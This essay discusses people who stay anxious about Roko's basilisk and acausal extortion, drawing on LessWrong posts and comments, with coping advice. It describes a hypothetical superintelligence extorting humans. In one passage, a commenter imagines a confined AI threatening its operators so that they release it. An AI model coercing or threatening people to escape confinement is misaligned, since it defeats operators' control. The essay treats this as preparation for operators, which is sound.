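Some people stay afraid of acausal extortion after reading the arguments against it, even when they can't find a mistake in them. Nobody knows how many, because most of the evidence is second-hand. In 2010 Roko mentioned a colleague who was having nightmares. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* later recalled a man the basilisk had upset very badly, and described him as having strong emotions and being inclined to anxiety and obsession. In 2023 Critch wrote that a few people had told him thinking about acausal trade had been bad for the mental health of people they knew. These accounts contain no names or diagnoses, and some of them may be about the same people.

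The most regular observations of this worry come from LessWrong's moderators. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Arnold reported that about once a month a new user wrote a post worrying about Roko's basilisk or another form of acausal extortion. Readers of the forum see fewer of these posts, because a moderator has to approve each new user's first post, and one moderator has said that they often reject them. The moderators presumably see only some of the people who worry, since most of the worry in the 2016 survey was brief, and someone whose fear passes quickly has little reason to write to a forum.

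Arnold also guessed offhand that depression or anxiety needing medical treatment plays a part in more than 30% of cases where the worry lasts over a month. Even if he is right, this wouldn't show that the basilisk made anyone ill, because both conditions are common and a person who is already anxious may fix on the basilisk as the reason for their anxiety.

He knows about 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion. Some work on AI safety, and others hold ordinary jobs, go hiking or make music. People frightened by the subject may have avoided it, and so never joined his circle of friends. Still, his experience is evidence against the idea that anyone who really understood the arguments would be afraid.

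### Why another answer seldom helps

LessWrong users used to answer these newcomers with reasons not to worry. According to Arnold, the newcomer would then ask about a special case the answer hadn't covered. He came to think that no explanation would satisfy them, because they could always suspect they had misunderstood it and were still vulnerable. He calls this an anxiety loop, in which worrying mostly leads to more worrying. The reader who had been thinking about the subject for ten months commented that this had happened to them. They had spent a couple of days reading about their fears, including Arnold's post, and felt stuck.

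One exchange on the forum went much as Arnold describes. A new user accepted that humans can't model a superintelligence well enough for it to extort them, but imagined an alien who controlled a superintelligence and whose mind was easier to model. Others replied that there could be countless aliens with conflicting demands, so nobody could know what to do. The user answered that this made things worse, because some alien would then punish people whatever they did. After many messages, one of those replying wrote that they were tired of the topic.

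The many-threateners objection is about whether to comply, but the user wanted to know how much danger there was, and dangers can balance each other and still be large. A better answer to that question is that humans know too little to be worth extorting. This applies to the alien too, since nobody on Earth knows anything about its mind.

Frightened people also often want certainty, which arguments about minds that don't exist yet can't provide. One worried user asked for a single clear reason that would hold however deeply a person had already gone into the subject. When an answer makes the danger seem less likely, a frightened person can imagine a worse harm, lose the reassurance, and look for another answer.

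The basilisk supposedly threatens only people who have thought about it, so the reader who worried for ten months was mainly afraid that she had thought about it in too much detail. Anyone who tries to check whether their thoughts were too detailed has to go through them again, which gives them new thoughts to check.

Clinicians see a similar pattern in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts that relieve them. A woman who fears that she left the gas on may repeatedly ask her husband whether she turned it off. His answer calms her for a while, but the doubt comes back. On the usual cognitive-behavioural account, the brief relief encourages her to ask again and keeps the problem going. Psychologists describe reassurance-seeking in other forms of anxiety in much the same way. A standard treatment for OCD, exposure and response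 prevention, helps patients face the doubt without asking or checking, so that they learn they can tolerate it.

The resemblance is not enough to diagnose anyone. Arnold was describing people who post on a forum, and someone may ask many questions about acausal extortion only because the subject is hard and the existing answers are incomplete. A person with OCD can also ask a good question. The husband can check the stove, but nobody can observe a future superintelligence, so even a calm person has to leave some questions about it unanswered.

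### Whether to stop thinking about it

Arnold argues that frightened readers would do better to think about something else, whether or not acausal trade is risky. If it is risky, thinking about it is dangerous, and if it isn't, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time.

This ignores the possibility, which Arnold lists earlier in his post, that the threat is real and a person can do something about it. With most dangers, that possibility matters most. Someone who finds a lump should see a doctor, even though worrying won't cure cancer and is a waste of time if the lump is harmless. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the April 2026 post arguing that a person needs to understand only a small part of an AI's mind, makes a similar objection. Its author thinks that people who have already considered the basilisk in depth can't undo that, so ignoring the threat could be a bad mistake if it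 were real.

Arnold's list has four possibilities, and more thinking would help in only one of them:

| What might be true | What more thinking would do for her |
|---|---|
| Acausal extortion is unlikely | Use up her time and keep her anxious |
| It is likely, but she can't do anything about it | Use up her time and keep her anxious |
| It is likely, and thinking about it makes her more vulnerable | Put her in more danger |
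| It is likely, and she can do something about it | Help her, if she found the right thing to do |

Seeing a doctor about a lump is useful because the doctor can identify it and may be able to treat it. The obvious response to the basilisk is to comply, but a worried person has no good reason to think that complying would make her safer. Her other option is to refuse, which takes no further thought.

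So Arnold's conclusion holds for acausal extortion, although the same argument would be a bad one about most other dangers. It depends on the earlier reasons for thinking that compliance wouldn't protect her, and won't persuade someone who rejects all of them. It is also an argument only against continuing to look into the threat after reading the main arguments once or twice, since further reading is unlikely to reveal a protective measure that everyone else has missed.

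Telling a frightened person that her thoughts might be dangerous can also backfire, because it gives her a reason to monitor them. Arnold admits that it is hard to avoid thinking about something on request. Elsewhere in the post, he tells readers flatly that they can't hurt themselves by imagining a future AI. This reassurance fits poorly with his warning, but it is better argued and probably more useful to someone who is already scared.

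### Whether advice about feelings is an answer

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* objected that the people Arnold wanted to help would be indignant at the suggestion that they move on. The commenter wrote that making this the goal meant not taking a question seriously, and that trying to change someone's feelings is not an argument. Another worried user had complained on the forum that advice to find a distraction was like telling a depressed person to just be happy. A moderator replied with a different comparison: a depressed person says life is terrible for a particular reason, but stays depressed after a friend disproves it because the reason was never really the cause.

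That may well describe many of the people who write to LessWrong, but a worried reader can't assume that it describes her. Arnold suggests that anyone who has been very distressed for more than a week should consider several explanations. She may be responding proportionately to an important question, or she may just find it interesting. She may have come across something frightening and confusing, and fallen into a spiral that now has little to do with finding out whether it is true. Or she may be anxious for an unrelated reason and have blamed it on acausal extortion. Arnold thinks a spiral or an unrelated anxiety is more likely than curiosity or a proportionate response in someone who is distressed, but he admits that it is hard for the person herself to tell.

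Arnold accepted part of the complaint. He rewrote the opening of his post to explain more and persuade less, and said that ideally the post would have explained how to tell an irrational fixation from a reasonable response to something scary. This distinction matters to him because he thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and he doesn't want people to dismiss that danger. He wants them to take it in, perhaps grieve, and then do whatever seems right. But he acknowledged that a newcomer probably finds the arguments about AI and acausal extortion about equally bewildering.

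The commenter suggested a more practical reason to stop, which is that there is no feasible way of learning more. Curious people can't wait until they know enough, because they will always want to know more than current theory can tell them. Many questions would be hugely important if anyone could make progress on them, but nobody knows how to begin. A frightened person can accept this reason while still believing that the question is serious and unsettled, which is an advantage over calling the worry irrational.

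### Silence or explanation

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reprints a 2014 comment in which Yudkowsky explained why he was withholding some of his objections to the basilisk. He wrote that experts on an information hazard should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular proposal fails. He had already partly broken this rule by describing some obstacles to the basilisk. He added that, as far as he knew, the basilisk didn't work and nobody had "actually been bitten by it".

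Unpublished objections do little to reassure a worried person. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* raises the possibility that Yudkowsky has no further objections and claimed to have some in order to reassure people. His silence is poor evidence of danger, because his rule is to keep quiet about any potential hazard, even one he considers almost certainly harmless. He would have behaved in much the same way whether or not the danger was real. His claim to have further objections shouldn't make anyone much more confident that the threat fails either, since it doesn't change how strong his published objections are.

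Critch prefers explanation, and thinks that careful reasoning dispels any powerful information hazard here. He thinks the harm he had heard about came mostly from bad framing, especially from focusing on the worst possible trades instead of healthy or normal ones. If he is right, explaining the subject clearly should help people more than silence would.

A commenter asked Critch whether he had consulted other researchers before publishing, and whether he had considered the "unilateralist's curse". This is the problem that when several people decide separately whether to publish something, whoever most underestimates the danger decides for all of them. Suppose ten people know of a harmful idea, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

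1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

This is a good reason to consult others before publishing a new variant of the basilisk, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about the flaws in Roko's version, which has been public for years.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* argues that Yudkowsky handled the affair badly in 2010, whatever he thought of the argument. If he thought somebody might fix the argument, he shouldn't have rebuked Roko loudly in a public discussion. If he never thought so, or changed his mind after more analysis, a continuing ban was an ineffective way to teach people to handle real hazards carefully.

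Commenters under that post disagreed about whether suppressing dangerous ideas works. One thought suppression was unlikely to work on the internet, and that finding a defence against the idea would usually be more successful. Another pointed out that people hear only about the failures, because successful suppression goes unnoticed. The ban on the basilisk did fail, but this selection effect is a good reason not to draw a general rule from it.

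A third commenter saw some value in knowing about the argument. An AI that wanted its operators to release it from confinement might make a similar threat, and an operator who had never seen the argument might panic and agree. One who already knew the argument and the replies to it would be better prepared.

Explaining the idea can also do harm, because it can distress people without exposing them to extortion. Critch's claim is mainly about information that would be dangerous to know, so it could be entirely correct even though the reader of ten months found his approach "a bit more scary". LessWrong's moderators seem to have compromised by keeping general explanations available but often declining to publish a newcomer's own list of fears. This lets people find the arguments without starting another long exchange of answers and exceptions, but it may leave some newcomers feeling that nobody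 will take them seriously.

### What people have suggested

Arnold's general advice is to get enough sleep and exercise, eat well and spend time with friends. Someone who struggles to exercise could start with a ten-minute walk. If the thoughts are intrusive and persistent, he suggests asking a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety. He also expects a therapist to help, though finding a suitable one may take some searching. Anyone who finds that too difficult could talk to friends or try a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the habits of thought and behaviour that keep a problem going.

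He had not tested any of this. He called his suggestions first guesses, said he didn't know what worked, and had never seen anyone go from really worried to not worried. He asked readers who had recovered to describe what had helped them. Most of the advice would be reasonable for anyone under strain and is unlikely to do harm, but we can't infer from that how well it works against this particular fear.

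Arnold's most specific suggestion is for people whose friends dismiss the problem. He drafted a request for them to use, which asks a friend to take the question seriously for a couple of hours, over one or two conversations, so that the worried person can understand it well enough to move on. He included the time limit because friends are sometimes nervous about taking on a problem that never seems to get better. The limit may also help the worried person, since a friend who agreed to answer every new question could end up prolonging the worry. Arnold recommends talking in person or by video because the conversation is partly meant to make things feel fairly normal, and text conveys that less well.

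He also suggests that people who can't leave the subject alone think about Critch's ideas on what a society of distant civilisations might agree on. This seems the riskiest of his suggestions, because it gives an anxious person something less threatening to think about but keeps her on the same topic. For similar reasons, Arnold doubts that anyone should try to contribute to research on acausal trade while distressed about it. He compares this to wanting to text an ex at two in the morning, which is probably a good idea only once the urge has weakened.

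One commenter who strongly agreed about therapy added that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help someone with anxiety about it. A frightened person also doesn't need to settle the argument before asking for help. Anyone who is thinking of harming themselves should contact a doctor, the emergency services or a crisis line straight away.
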